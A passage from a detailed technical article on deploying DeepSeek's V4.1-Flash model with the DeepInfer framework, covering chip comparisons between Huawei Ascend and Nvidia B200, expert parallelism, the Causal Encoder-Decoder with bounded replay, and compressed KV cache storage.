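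DeepInfer's maintenance is harder to judge. DeepSeek has promised to publish the inference code for future models in it, but has not said how many people will work on it or how fast they will fix faults. The work is manageable for now because DeepInfer supports only one model and two families of chips. vLLM and SGLang are better placed for maintenance because their teams have founded companies, Inferact and RadixArk, that have each raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to SemiAnalysis. An operator who chooses DeepInfer should have engineers who can repair it themselves.

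## Choosing the chips and dividing the model among them

DeepInfer runs on Huawei's Ascend 950 and on Nvidia's SM100 chips, which are Blackwell data-centre GPUs such as the B200 and GB200. It does not run on Nvidia's older Hopper chips.

### What Ascend support offers

DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its main kernel libraries on 30 September 2026. In October, outsiders still could not tell how well DeepInfer ran on Ascend chips because, as Riley noted at the time, all the benchmarks published with the framework came from Nvidia chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December DeepSeek released the code it uses in production on the Ascend 950, along with figures from two hours of live traffic.

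The average request in those two hours had about 98,000 input tokens, of which 97.2% were already in the cache. Half the users waited 277 milliseconds or less for the first token, and they then received about 138 tokens per second. The Chinese news site iFeng reported that each chip prefilled 26,030 tokens per second at full load. DeepSeek's announcement also gives 929,600 tokens per second, but that includes cached tokens.

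TMTPost's Chinese-language analysis *Hardware 5.7 Times Apart, Measured Results Only 2.7* compares the Ascend 950DT with the B200. Its figures are approximate readings from DeepSeek's own charts. Both tests spread the experts over 64 chips and used contexts of about 130,000 tokens.

| Requests per chip during decode | Ascend 950DT, tokens per second per chip | B200, tokens per second per chip | Ascend as a share of B200 |
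|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

By its specifications, the B200 has 5.6 times the computing power with 8-bit numbers and twice the memory bandwidth. With eight requests per chip, it is only 7% faster, so neither arithmetic nor memory access can be taking up most of the time. Most of it probably goes to starting kernels and waiting for other chips. The B200's stronger hardware makes more of a difference as the batch grows.

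The Ascend's 93% of the B200's throughput is of little use to an operator, because a chip handling only eight requests produces very expensive tokens. TMTPost infers from the speed of 138 tokens per second that DeepSeek's Ascend chips handle about 64 requests each, and at that batch size the table puts the Ascend at 47% of the B200's throughput. Even 47% overstates the Ascend's relative performance, because the B200's users get their answers twice as fast at that batch size. If both chips gave each user about 138 tokens per second, the B200 could handle between 128 and 256 requests and would produce roughly three times as many tokens as the Ascend. The gap in prefill is similar, with the Ascend at about 37% of the B200's throughput.

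Better software is unlikely to close this gap, because DeepSeek's Ascend attention kernels already use most of the available computing power. According to *DeepSeek Revealed: Each Ascend Card Earns 118 Yuan an Hour* (Zhao, 2026, in Chinese), a November update raised their use to 98.5% in prefill and 86.1% in decode. The public code is up to 5% slower overall than DeepSeek's own because it lacks one hand-tuned piece of the attention library.

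Independent results are scarce. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested an Ascend 950PR, a sister version of the 950DT, for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They found, for example, that the time for a memory read rose from 134 to 391 nanoseconds as they used more of the chip. Such tests help kernel programmers, but they don't show how many V4.1-Flash users the chip can serve. Shan and Patel also found many variants of the 950PR and 950DT with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, so a buyer should check that the variant on offer is the one DeepSeek measured.

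For an operator who can buy either chip, the Ascend makes sense only if it costs about a third as much per hour to run as a B200. DeepSeek has another reason to use the Ascend, because US export rules limit its access to Nvidia's chips.

### How large the model is

Besides the 552 billion parameters of its main network, which DeepSeek calls the backbone, V4.1-Flash has another 196 billion in a component called Engram.

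Almost the entire backbone consists of experts. In addition to its 384 routed experts, each of the 40 layers has one shared expert that every token uses. An expert's three matrices have 5,120 × 2,304 numbers each, so the routed experts contain

$$40 \times 384 \times 3 \times 5{,}120 \times 2{,}304 \approx 544 \text{ billion parameters}$$

The rest of the backbone, including attention, has about 8 billion parameters. An operator can therefore copy the attention parameters onto every chip but has to divide the experts among the chips.

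Engram is a set of lookup tables. The model calculates a row number from the latest two, three or four tokens and adds that row's contents to its calculation. The row number depends only on the text, so the framework can work out which rows it needs and fetch them before the layer starts. DeepSeek can therefore keep the tables in the machines' ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the HBM on the chips. At one byte per parameter, the tables take up 196 GB.

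### Dividing requests, prompts and experts

DeepInfer uses data parallelism for attention. Each chip has its own copy of the attention parameters and handles its own requests. If 4,096 users are waiting for answers from 64 chips, each chip serves 64 users and stores their KV caches. The chips don't need to exchange anything to compute attention, because each one already has the earlier tokens of its own requests.

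The common alternative is tensor parallelism, which cuts each matrix into pieces and gives every chip one piece. All the chips then work on every token and have to combine their partial results in each layer. According to TMTPost's account of its deployment Q&A, DeepSeek rejects this approach because of the communication it requires, and sees no reason to use it if the model fits in memory and responds fast enough without it. Tensor parallelism would also waste memory with V4.1-Flash, whose 64 attention heads all read the same compressed cache entries. Chips that divided the heads would each need a full copy of the cache.

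Context parallelism divides a single long prompt among several chips. Each chip takes one stretch of tokens and receives the keys and values it needs from the earlier stretches. DeepSeek trains on sequences of up to a million tokens this way. In serving, the method can shorten the wait for a very long prompt. A B200 that prefills 80,000 tokens per second would need 12.5 seconds for a million new tokens, while eight of them could at best finish in about 1.6 seconds. Context parallelism does little for short prompts or for agents whose context is mostly cached.

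Expert parallelism (EP) gives each chip a share of the experts in every layer, which requires the dispatch and combine steps that DeepEP handles. DeepSeek uses groups of 2 to 8 chips for prefill and 64 to 128 for decode, according to Leiphone.

| Chips in the group | Routed experts per chip in each layer | Expert parameters per chip | Time for a B200 to read them once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (EP2) | 192 | 272 billion | 34 ms |
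| 8 (EP8) | 48 | 68 billion | 8.5 ms |
| 64 (EP64) | 6 | 8.5 billion | 1.1 ms |
| 128 (EP128) | 3 | 4.2 billion | 0.5 ms |

The reading times assume one byte per parameter and a memory bandwidth of 8 TB per second. Four-bit parameters would halve these times. EP2 on B200s would also require them, because 272 GB is more than the roughly 180 GB of memory on each chip. However, vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* reports that just two of the newest chips, B300s with 288 GB each, can hold DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters.

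### Why decode needs a larger group than prefill

Reading an expert's parameters from memory is efficient only if many tokens share the reading. If a group has $G$ chips, each chip processes $b$ tokens per step, and every token uses six of the 384 experts, each expert receives on average

$$\frac{6bG}{384} = \frac{bG}{64} \text{ tokens}$$

A B200 can perform about 560 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Each one-byte parameter is used in two operations per token, so an expert needs about 280 tokens before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits the speed.

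In decode, each request contributes only one token per step (or a few with speculative decoding). With 64 requests per chip, an expert gets 8 tokens in an EP8 group and 64 in an EP64 group, because eight times as many chips send it work. Each chip in the EP64 group also reads only an eighth as many parameters. In DeepSeek's tests, EP64 gave higher throughput than EP8 across the whole range it measured.

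During prefill, each expert gets plenty of tokens even when the group of chips is small. In DeepSeek's tests, each chip processed at least 8,192 tokens per step, which gives an expert 256 tokens in a group of two chips and 1,024 in a group of eight. A larger group would only add communication, so DeepSeek chooses the smallest prefill group whose memory can hold the model.

The earlier V3 and R1 models needed 32 chips for a prefill group and 144 for a decode group, according to BestHub's *Why EP Outperforms TP for Deepseek V3/R1 Inference*. DeepSeek was then using H800s with 80 GB of memory each, which probably explains much of the difference in prefill.

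Large groups can also save memory. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), which describes serving another company's large MoE model on 128 H200s, lists more room for KV caches as one of the main benefits. V4.1-Flash needs the extra room less, because the global KV for 64 requests of 98,000 tokens each takes only about 5.6 GB.

A decode group can also be too large. DeepSeek warns that once memory bandwidth no longer limits speed, adding chips only increases the time they spend communicating and waiting for one another. The vLLM project reports the same overhead in its own tests of expert parallelism with DeepSeek's models.

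Communication between the chips also determines which machines are suitable. If tokens are sent in the same formats as in V4, each one generates about 3.7 MB of traffic over the 40 layers. A B200 that produces 17,900 tokens per second would therefore send at least 66 GB per second. In an EP64 group built from ordinary eight-GPU machines, seven eighths of this traffic would have to leave the machine, but a typical 400-gigabit network card carries only 50 GB per second. The direct links in an NVL72 system carry 900 GB per second, which is easily enough for an EP64 group.

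DeepSeek's own layout follows the same logic, according to Wallstreetcn, with common eight-chip machines for prefill and "supernodes" of 64 to 128 chips connected by fast links for decode. Memory can be another reason to buy different hardware for the two stages. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes a deployment on Nvidia's older H20 chips that used the 96 GB version for prefill and the 141 GB version for decode, where every active request needs space for its cache.

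### Keeping the chips in the same stage

Expert parallelism makes the chips in a group depend on one another. Suppose 64 chips are decoding and one of them receives a new contract. If that chip starts prefill on its own, it will send thousands of tokens into an exchange while the other 63 are set up for a decode exchange of a few dozen. This mismatch can stall the whole group.

This can happen in DeepInfer's normal mode, in which the same chips handle both stages. Leiphone describes how the scheduler prevents it by having the chips vote before they change stage. The operator can choose between two rules:

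- Under ALL, the group starts prefill only when every chip involved is ready for it. Few chips sit idle, but a lone request may wait a long time.
- Under ANY, a request on one chip is enough to start prefill for the whole group. New users wait less, but other chips may have nothing to do during that step.

Both rules set a minimum time between switches, so a steady trickle of new requests can't keep interrupting answers already in progress.

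The chips may vote for prefill when none of them can run it. For example, the chip with the new contract may have no free cache memory. DeepInfer therefore has each chip plan its work after the vote and then checks the results across the group. If no chip has scheduled a prefill, they all go back to decode. If some have, the others run an empty prefill step, in which they process no prompt of their own but still take part in every exchange. When the framework prepares steps in advance, the main processors can handle part of this coordination, leaving the accelerator chips free to calculate.

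vLLM uses a similar vote for a different decision. Its chips agree as a group before they split a batch in two to overlap communication with arithmetic.

Running prefill and decode on separate machines removes most of these conflicts, because every chip in a group then does the same kind of work. But a chip without any requests must still take part, because it holds experts needed to process the other chips' tokens.

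### Spreading the load of popular experts

A chip that holds a popular expert also delays the rest of its group, and the delay gets worse as the group grows. Suppose one expert receives four times as many tokens as the average and the others receive about the average. In an EP8 group, the chip with this expert also holds 47 ordinary experts, so its load is only 6% above normal. In an EP64 group, it holds five others, and its load is 50% above normal. In an EP128 group, it has twice the normal load. This is another reason to keep prefill groups small. In decode, the delay is proportionally smaller than these increases in load, because reading the parameters takes the same time regardless of the number of tokens.

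DeepSeek reduces the imbalance during training by giving each expert a correction, so that overused experts are selected less often and underused ones more often. V4.1-Flash has separate corrections for text and images because the two kinds of token tend to go to different experts. The corrections even out the load on the training data, but an insurer that processes only German contracts may still overload a few experts.

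DeepInfer handles the remaining imbalance with expert load balancing. DeepSeek's 2025 library for this makes extra copies of the busiest experts. For V3 and R1, DeepSeek added 32 copies to the 256 experts in each layer. If an operator gave every chip in an EP64 group room for one extra expert per layer of V4.1-Flash, the copies would take up about 1.4 GB per chip at one byte per parameter, a small share of a B200's memory. The choice of which experts to copy has to change with the traffic, because the busiest experts during office hours may not be the busiest at night.

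### What the minimum size means for a small company

Riley reports that the smallest deployment DeepSeek describes as efficient has 64 GPUs for prefill and 64 for decode. The decode GPUs form a single EP64 group, while the prefill GPUs are split into at least eight independent groups.

The equal split suits some agent workloads. At DeepSeek's B200 speeds, 64 prefill chips can process about 5.1 million new tokens per second, and 64 decode chips handling 64 requests each can produce about 1.1 million. That is 4.4 new input tokens per output token, close to the ratio of 4.1 for the median coding-agent step in the TraceLab study. The median GitHub Copilot call has a ratio of about 20, so a workload of such calls would need over four times as many prefill chips for the same number of decode chips. DeepSeek automatically adjusts the ratio of prefill to decode chips as its traffic changes.

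A small company can't keep such a system busy. To be fully used, the decode half alone would have to generate 4,096 answers at once. A company with 200 programmers, each running two agents that never stop generating, would have only 400 requests running, or about six per chip. According to DeepSeek's charts, a B200 with eight requests produces less than a sixth as many tokens as one with 64, so each token would cost more than six times as much.

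Matching DeepSeek's efficiency takes at least 128 GPUs, but a single machine with eight B200s can run the model. It has about 1,440 GB of HBM, more than twice what the backbone needs at one byte per parameter, and Engram can stay in the machine's ordinary memory. The same 400 requests would come to 50 per chip. Reading the experts would take at least 8.5 milliseconds per step, so each agent would get at most about 118 tokens per second before any gain from speculative decoding. The company would pay more per token than DeepSeek does, but far less than if it rented 128 GPUs and left them mostly idle. For live agents, it would also need the server and cache storage that DeepInfer lacks, so another framework or a hosted service is the easier choice.

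Offline work suits DeepInfer better at this size. The insurer's 200,000 contracts, at 4,096 tokens each, come to 819 million tokens. Eight B200s could prefill them in about 21 minutes at the speeds DeepSeek reports, though writing the summaries would take more time. The insurer could rent one machine and return it the same day.

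## Processing the prompt with half the computation

The insurer's eight GPUs can prefill 200,000 contracts in 21 minutes partly because V4.1-Flash runs most of each contract through only half of the model's layers. Every prompt token goes through the first 20 of the 40 layers, but only the last 128 go through the other 20. Answer tokens go through all 40, so the model uses 16 billion parameters per token in decode but only 8 billion in prefill.

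In each layer, a token uses six routed experts with a combined 212 million parameters, or about 8.5 billion over 40 layers. Attention and the other parts that every token uses add a little under 8 billion, for a total of 16 billion. A token that stops after 20 layers uses half of that.

### The Causal Encoder-Decoder

An ordinary model runs every prompt token through every layer, although the framework discards most of the last layer's outputs. Each of these outputs is a prediction of the next token. The user has already written the prompt, so the framework needs only the prediction after its final token, which becomes the first token of the answer. For all the other tokens, the upper layers run only to fill the KV cache. Each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so a token has to go through layers 1 to 39 before layer 40 can compute its key and value.

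DeepSeek calls its way around this the Causal Encoder-Decoder (CED). Layers 1 to 20 form the encoder and layers 21 to 40 the decoder. Let $H_l$ be the output of layer $l$, $W_l$ a matrix that DeepSeek set in training, and $C_l$ the entries that layer $l$ reads from the global KV. Then

$$C_l = H_{l-1}W_l \ \text{ in an ordinary layer}, \qquad C_l = H_{20}W_l \ \text{ in a decoder layer}$$

Once layer 20 has finished, the framework can therefore fill the decoder's global KV without running the decoder. V4.1-Flash needs only one projection to do this, because layer 21 makes the entries and the 19 layers above it reuse them. The projection matrix has about 2.6 million parameters, compared with the roughly 400 million a token uses in a full layer, so this step takes very little computation.

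In older encoder-decoder models, the encoder processes each token using the text both before and after it, so adding a sentence at the end changes the results for everything earlier. V4.1-Flash's encoder is causal, meaning that the result for each token depends only on that token and the text before it. An agent's cache therefore stays valid as its history grows.

DeepSeek took the idea from YOCO, a design from Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University described in *You Only Cache Once* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2024). YOCO's lower half produces a single global KV cache, which every layer in the upper half reads. YOCO cut prefill for a 512,000-token prompt from 180 seconds to less than 6. Skipping half the layers explains only a factor of about two. The rest of the speedup came mainly from the lower half, which uses kinds of attention that need less computation because they don't compare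 every token with the whole context.

CED differs from YOCO in both its encoder and its decoder. The encoder has its own global KV, so it can look up distant text, and each decoder layer has a sliding window in addition to the shared entries.

DeepSeek says that CED performs about as well as its baseline, although one would expect the shortcut to reduce quality. When layer 35 looks up a distant token, it finds the token as layer 20 left it, without the 14 further layers of processing that an ordinary model would have added. In *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested CED independently on small models that they trained from scratch. They measured bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better. At 150 million parameters, the CED model scored 0.8716 and an ordinary one 0.8747. CED was also slightly ahead at the two other sizes.

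CED did worse at exact recall. Leng and colleagues tested this by repeating a 1,024-token passage, so that a model could predict the second copy by looking up the first. The CED models were worse by 0.106 bits per byte at 90 million parameters and by 0.014 at 150 million. At 340 million, the differences among all the designs were small. The trend is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about a 552-billion-parameter model reading a million tokens, because the models tested had no experts, no compressed cache and a context of only 2,048 tokens.

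The same experiments suggest that the encoder's work is hard to replace. Some of the models ran four of their 12 layers eight times. Repeating decoder layers brought only 16% to 40% of the improvement from repeating encoder layers, although both versions used the same amount of computation per answer token. The decoder can reread the global KV many times, but it can't improve its contents.

### Why prefill can't simply stop at layer 20

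If the decoder used only global KV, only the final prompt token would have to go through these upper layers. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) makes this point about a simplified version of the design that leaves out the decoder's sliding windows.

In sliding-window attention (SWA), each token attends only to the last 128 tokens, including itself. The computation per token stays the same however long the context grows, but the window alone can't directly connect clause 40 of a contract to clause 2. From the third layer on, the global KV provides that connection.

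Each layer computes the keys and values for its window from the output of the layer directly below, so the decoder's shortcut doesn't apply to the windows. For example, processing the first answer token at layer 30 requires the layer-30 keys and values of the last prompt tokens, which can be computed only after those tokens have gone through layers 21 to 29.

Running just the last 128 tokens through the decoder doesn't reproduce those values exactly. The earliest of the 128 has a window too, which reaches back over another 127 tokens. Those tokens have windows of their own in the layer below. Each layer adds roughly 128 tokens to what the framework needs, and over the decoder's 20 layers the total comes to

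$$20 \times 128 = 2{,}560 \text{ tokens}$$

Rebuilding the windows adds little computation to processing a new prompt of 100,000 tokens. But if an agent adds a few hundred tokens to a long history, rebuilding them would take more computation than reading the new text.

### Decoder SWA Bounded Replay

DeepSeek's solution is to run only the last 128 prompt tokens through the decoder and accept that the result is approximate. It calls this Decoder SWA Bounded Replay. (Encoder SWA Bounded Replay does something similar for the lower layers when their stored windows are missing.)

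Take a prompt of 10,000 tokens. The replay starts at token 9,873, and no window may reach back beyond that point. Token 10,000 still has its full window of 128 tokens. Token 9,873 should see tokens 9,746 to 9,873 but sees only itself. In general, if the replay starts at position $s$, the token at position $i$ attends to the positions from

$$\max(s,\ i-127) \ \text{ to } \ i$$

The errors build up from layer to layer. In layer 21, the window's keys and values are still correct, because they are computed directly from the output of layer 20. But every replayed token except the last has part of its window missing, so its output from layer 21 is slightly wrong, and layer 22 computes its keys and values from that output.

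Two things limit the damage. First, the replayed tokens still have access to the whole context through the global KV, which the replay leaves in place, as *Post-Boundary Bridge* (2026) notes. Second, DeepSeek uses the rebuilt windows only for the current answer and never stores them for later requests, so an agent's long history doesn't accumulate errors from this source. Within an answer, the effect should be strongest at the start. After 128 answer tokens, the replayed entries have left every window, although they have already influenced the tokens that replaced them.

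DeepSeek also had a reason to expect the older tokens to matter little. Information can in theory travel 2,560 tokens through 20 stacked windows, but it fades at each step. DeepSeek cites earlier research which found that such windows have a real effect over a much shorter distance.

### Counting the work

A convenient unit is one token going through one layer, or a token-layer pass. With $N$ new tokens, $L$ layers and a window of $n_{\text{win}}$ tokens, prefill takes

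$$N \times \frac{L}{2} + n_{\text{win}} \times \frac{L}{2} = 20N + 2{,}560 \text{ passes}$$

The first term is the encoder's work on the new tokens, and the second is the replay. An ordinary 40-layer model needs $40N$ passes. For a new prompt of 10,000 tokens, that is 400,000 passes, while V4.1-Flash needs 202,560.

| New tokens | All 40 layers | With bounded replay | Share of the full work |
|---|---|---|---|
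| 128 | 5,120 | 5,120 | 100% |
| 500 | 20,000 | 12,560 | 63% |
| 875 (median coding-agent step in the TraceLab study) | 35,000 | 20,060 | 57% |
| 5,000 (median GitHub Copilot call) | 200,000 | 102,560 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 400,000 | 202,560 | 51% |

The saving approaches one half for long inputs and disappears at 128 new tokens, so an agent that makes many tiny tool calls benefits less. The number of passes is also only a guide to time, because some passes take longer than others. For example, some layers search the whole context for the 512 best entries, and others reuse the result.

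The replay matters most when a short addition follows a long cached history. With 500 new tokens, the encoder needs 10,000 passes. Rebuilding the decoder's windows exactly would take up to 51,200 more passes (2,560 tokens through 20 layers), while the bounded replay takes 2,560 passes. An optimized engine could avoid nearly half of the exact rebuild's passes, because the higher layers need fewer tokens. But it would also have to run about 2,000 cached tokens through the encoder again, since the KV cache doesn't contain their layer-20 outputs.

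An ordinary model with everything in its cache would need only 20,000 passes for the same 500 tokens. With exact rebuilding, CED would need about three times as much computation for short agent steps. It would break even at 2,560 new tokens, far above the median for a coding-agent step.

### How much the approximation affects the answers

DeepSeek says the effect on response quality is negligible. As a precaution, it also simulated the replay during post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and use tools, so the model was trained to answer from approximate windows. A company that trains V4.1-Flash further on its own data without simulating the replay might lose some of that benefit.

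DeepSeek's description of the method gives no scores with the replay on and off, so readers can't tell how small "negligible" is. The company found no systematic loss in its tests, but it warns that rebuilding the windows approximately may harm the model in cases it didn't test. It plans more stress tests at the points where a request resumes from a cache.

LMSYS compared V4.1-Flash with and without the replay on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, and the model gave 453 correct answers out of 480 both times. A sample of that size could easily miss a difference of two or three percentage points. A bigger problem is that an AIME problem is usually a single paragraph, so the last 128 tokens contain most or all of the prompt, and the replay has little opportunity to introduce errors. The test shows that SGLang's version of the replay works, but it provides almost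 no evidence about long prompts.

A better test would use long prompts whose last few hundred tokens contain details the answer depends on, such as a table of figures followed by a question. It would compare the replay with full prefill on the same prompts, examine the first 128 tokens of each answer separately, and include agent tasks with hundreds of short steps. Operators can run a small version of this test on their own prompts because SGLang lets users turn the replay off.

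### What the model saves and what the framework saves

Saving this computation requires both a model with this design and a framework that uses the shortcut. No framework can do the same for Llama, for instance, because Llama's upper layers were trained to use keys and values made from their own inputs. Someone would have to train a new model. A framework can run V4.1-Flash without the shortcut by taking every prompt token through all 40 layers. The answers would be fine, but the operator would save no computation on prefill.

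For the 10,000-token prompt, a framework that stopped most tokens at layer 20 but rebuilt the windows exactly would need at most 251,200 passes. This saves 148,800 passes without any approximation, and the saving comes from the model's design. The bounded replay saves another 48,640 passes, about a quarter of the total saving. For the 500-token step, the design saves nothing unless the framework also uses the replay.

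Operators don't need DeepInfer to get this saving, because its competitors SGLang and vLLM also include the replay. LMSYS described an optional version for SGLang in September, and SGLang's *DeepSeek V4 1* documentation now lists it as on by default in the configurations that support it. vLLM turns it on by default on AMD chips, according to its guide to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

LMSYS measured prefill with the replay on and off, using batches of eight prompts of 8,000 tokens each. The replay raised throughput by a factor of 1.56 on eight H200s and 1.37 on four GB300s, less than the factor of almost 1.9 expected from the number of layer passes alone. That estimate already accounts for SGLang running 21 layers on every token instead of 20, because it runs the whole of layer 21 to obtain the decoder's global KV. Part of the gap probably arises because the two halves of the model take different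 amounts of time, since both Engram lookups and all four of the layers that produce global KV are among the 21 that always run. Fixed overhead, such as starting each batch, doesn't shrink either.

Some jobs need the full computation. SGLang automatically runs the whole prompt through all 40 layers when a user requests the probability of each prompt token, which researchers use to score existing text. Its documentation also advises turning the replay off for reinforcement learning when the serving engine's probabilities have to match those from the training software. SGLang also leaves the replay off by default with context parallelism, which splits very long prompts among several chips, so operators who use it should check whether the upper layers are running in full.

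## Storing the cache and building the missing parts of the service

In two hours of live traffic that DeepSeek described in December, 97.2% of the input tokens were already in the cache. Those tokens need no prefill, so keeping the cache saves DeepSeek far more work than halving the prefill does. But an operator has to store the cache, find it again and move it to the right chip, and DeepInfer includes little of the software needed to do this.

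### How the cache shrinks to 890 bytes per token

An ordinary model with 40 layers stores separate keys and values (KV) in each layer. V4.1-Flash stores global KV in only four, using a design that DeepSeek calls Compressed Sparse Attention 2 (CSA2).

Each entry in the global KV has two parts: the main KV, a list of 512 numbers that attention reads, and the indexer key, a list of 128 numbers. A small component called the indexer compares these keys with the current token and picks the 512 entries that attention reads.

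DeepSeek assigns each CSA2 layer one of three modes:

- In Full mode, the layer makes its own entries and picks its own 512.
- In Reindex mode, the layer takes the entries from an earlier layer but picks its own 512.
- In Reuse mode, the layer takes both the entries and the selection from earlier layers.

Every layer still computes its own query and its own sliding window, so two layers that read the same 512 entries can draw different information from them.

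| Layers | Modes | Global KV stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Sliding window only | None |
| 3–20 | Three groups, each with one Full layer and five Reuse layers | One entry per two tokens in each group |
| 21–40 | One Full layer, four Reindex layers and 15 Reuse layers | One entry per token |

DeepSeek stores the entries with four bits per number. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so each small group of numbers also has a shared scale factor of one byte. The main KV has one factor per 16 numbers and takes 256 + 32 = 288 bytes. The indexer key, in a standard format with one factor per 32 numbers, takes 64 + 4 = 68 bytes. An entry is therefore 356 bytes, and the total per token is

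$$\left(3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 1\right) \times 356 = 890 \text{ bytes}$$

Most of the memory saving comes from sharing entries across layers. If all 38 CSA2 layers kept their own entries at the same rates, they would need 29 entries per token, or about 10,300 bytes, instead of 890. Storing the main KV with eight bits per number instead of four would raise the 890 bytes to about 1,450.

A context of a million tokens therefore needs 0.89 GB, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needed. Llama-3.1-8B would need 131 GB. three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) gives a figure of over 130 TB for a model in 2022, but that includes a table of attention scores that later software no longer keeps in memory, so it is a poor guide to the cache's size.

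The model does not search its whole cache in every layer, because doing so would undo much of the benefit of a small cache. Layer 21 scores every entry in its cache and picks up to 2,048 promising blocks of eight entries each. The four Reindex layers then search only those blocks, which contain at most 16,384 entries. DeepSeek calculates that going from 4,000 to a million tokens of context increases the computation for each answer token by only a quarter.

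### What the compression might cost

DeepSeek reports only a marginal loss from four-bit storage. It simulated the rounding during post-training so that the model could adapt, and it kept the sliding windows at eight bits because rounding harms them more. The framework converts the stored numbers back to a larger format before attention, so the method saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. The conversion also lets the method work on chips that can't calculate with four-bit numbers.

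The effect of sharing is harder to isolate. On LongBench-V2, a test of long documents, the base version of V4.1-Flash scored 45.2, V4-Flash scored 44.7, and V4-Pro scored 51.5. On many of DeepSeek's other tests, V4.1-Flash came much closer to V4-Pro or beat it. The gap on LongBench-V2 may come from the cache, but V4-Pro also has about three times as many parameters. These base models predate DeepSeek's four-bit storage of the main KV, so their scores probably don't reflect the rounding.

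DeepSeek's figure of 890 bytes per token may not hold in other software. vLLM's guide to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reports that 38.5 GiB of cache memory on an H200 holds about 20 million tokens, or roughly 2,070 bytes per token. The guide's settings for Blackwell chips store the main KV at eight bits, which would explain part of the difference if the H200 does the same. The sliding windows also take up some of the space. The cache is still small at 2,070 bytes per token, but a plan for storage or network traffic based on DeepSeek's figure would be too low by a factor of more than two.

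### What DeepSeek stores and for how long

The sliding windows take up a fixed amount of memory per session, so they use only a small share of the chip's memory once the context is long. They take up a much larger share of storage, because the framework has to save a new copy at every point where a later request might resume. The hosting company Together AI made the same point about V4, where the windows take more space to store than the compressed parts of the cache.

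The median coding-agent step in the TraceLab study has 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens, and its global KV takes about 1 MB. If each window entry has 512 one-byte numbers, one copy of the windows of the 20 encoder layers takes 1.3 MB. V4 saved its windows twice per request, at the end of the prompt and at the end of the answer. If V4.1-Flash did the same, the windows would take more than twice as much storage as the step's global KV. In V4's service, the windows made up almost half of the stored cache.

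DeepSeek also found that a session reuses the windows within minutes, and that they are useless once the next turn begins. Global KV can be useful days later, for example when a user returns to an old conversation.

V4.1-Flash therefore stores the two separately. Global KV stays on solid-state drives (SSDs) for at least 72 hours. The encoder's windows go into a shared pool that uses 10% of each machine's main memory, and DeepSeek deletes them after a few minutes. On a machine with 2 TB of memory, that 10% would hold about 150,000 copies at 1.3 MB each. Keeping the windows off the SSDs roughly halves the stored cache, and the smaller global KV cuts the rest to a quarter, so V4.1-Flash needs about an eighth of the storage that V4-Flash did.

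The figures from the October release fit this plan. Wallstreetcn reports that DeepSeek keeps global KV for three days for agents and seven days for chatbots, and windows for about 180 seconds. The three days for agents match the 72 hours that the paper guarantees as a minimum. DeepSeek may keep chatbot KV for a week because chats are much shorter than agent sessions and so take up little storage.

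The same report puts the capacity of DeepSeek's 3FS storage at about 100 PiB, which is more than the retention periods seem to require. If 97.2% of the cluster's 155 trillion daily tokens come from the cache, as in the December traffic, about 4.3 trillion are new, and their global KV takes up 3.9 PB. A week of new tokens therefore needs 27 PB, about a quarter of the capacity. Spare copies to guard against disk failures probably account for part of the rest. The hit rate may also have been lower in October, which would leave more new tokens to store, and other clusters may share the storage.

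### When the windows are gone

Suppose a programmer leaves a 119,000-token session for an hour. The global KV is still on the SSDs when they return, but the windows are gone. To rebuild them exactly, the framework would have to rerun up to 5,120 tokens, 128 for each of the 40 layers. DeepSeek had proposed this method for V4 but found that it took too much computation in production.

With Encoder SWA Bounded Replay, the framework reruns only the last 128 cached tokens through the encoder, together with the programmer's new message. The replayed tokens rebuild the windows and leave the stored global KV unchanged. This adds 2,560 token-layer passes to a step that would otherwise take about 20,000. If the provider had deleted the whole cache, the encoder alone would need 2.4 million passes.

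This replay is approximate, like the decoder's, but its errors can last longer because the framework uses the rebuilt windows to compute the new message's global KV, then stores it for later requests. A small error can stay in the session's cache for days, and the exact result depends on where the session resumed.

Such replays are rare for any single request, because DeepSeek finds the windows in memory more than 98% of the time, but they are more likely over a long task. If each of 50 steps had an independent 2% chance of a miss, 64% of tasks would have at least one. Real misses probably cluster after long pauses, which would lower that share. DeepSeek says its experiments confirm that the replay barely affects the answers, but operators of long-running agents should test this by forcing a few misses in the middle of a task.

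### A cache store

A cache store saves the global KV after a request so that later requests can reuse it. It typically splits the text into blocks and computes a fingerprint for each block from all the tokens up to the block's end. When a new request arrives, the store finds the longest beginning that matches saved text and loads the KV for those blocks onto the chip, so the model prefills only the rest.

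DeepSeek's version combines 3FS, which anyone can download, with management software that the company has not released. The storage has to be fast as well as large. According to Wallstreetcn, it reads up to 10 TiB per second and writes up to 850 GiB per second. When Alibaba Cloud built its own cache store on 3FS, its engineers added a control system that installs the storage, repairs failures, adds capacity and keeps the data of different clusters apart.

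Most companies can manage with much less storage. At 890 bytes per token, a 119,000-token session takes up 106 MB. If 200 programmers each start 20 such sessions a day, three days of sessions take up about 1.3 TB, or 2.9 TB at the per-token size that vLLM's figures imply. Either amount fits on one large SSD, though a company would want a second copy.

vLLM can move this model's cache to main memory and to a file system from version 0.31.0 onwards. Its developers tested the feature on four H200s. They reloaded stored caches three times from memory and three times from disk after restarting the server, and the answers matched the originals each time. The test allowed contexts of only 16,384 tokens, so it shows that the feature works but not how it performs with long agent sessions. LMSYS announced a prefix cache and an extension into main memory for SGLang in April, but for V4, whose cache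 has a different layout.

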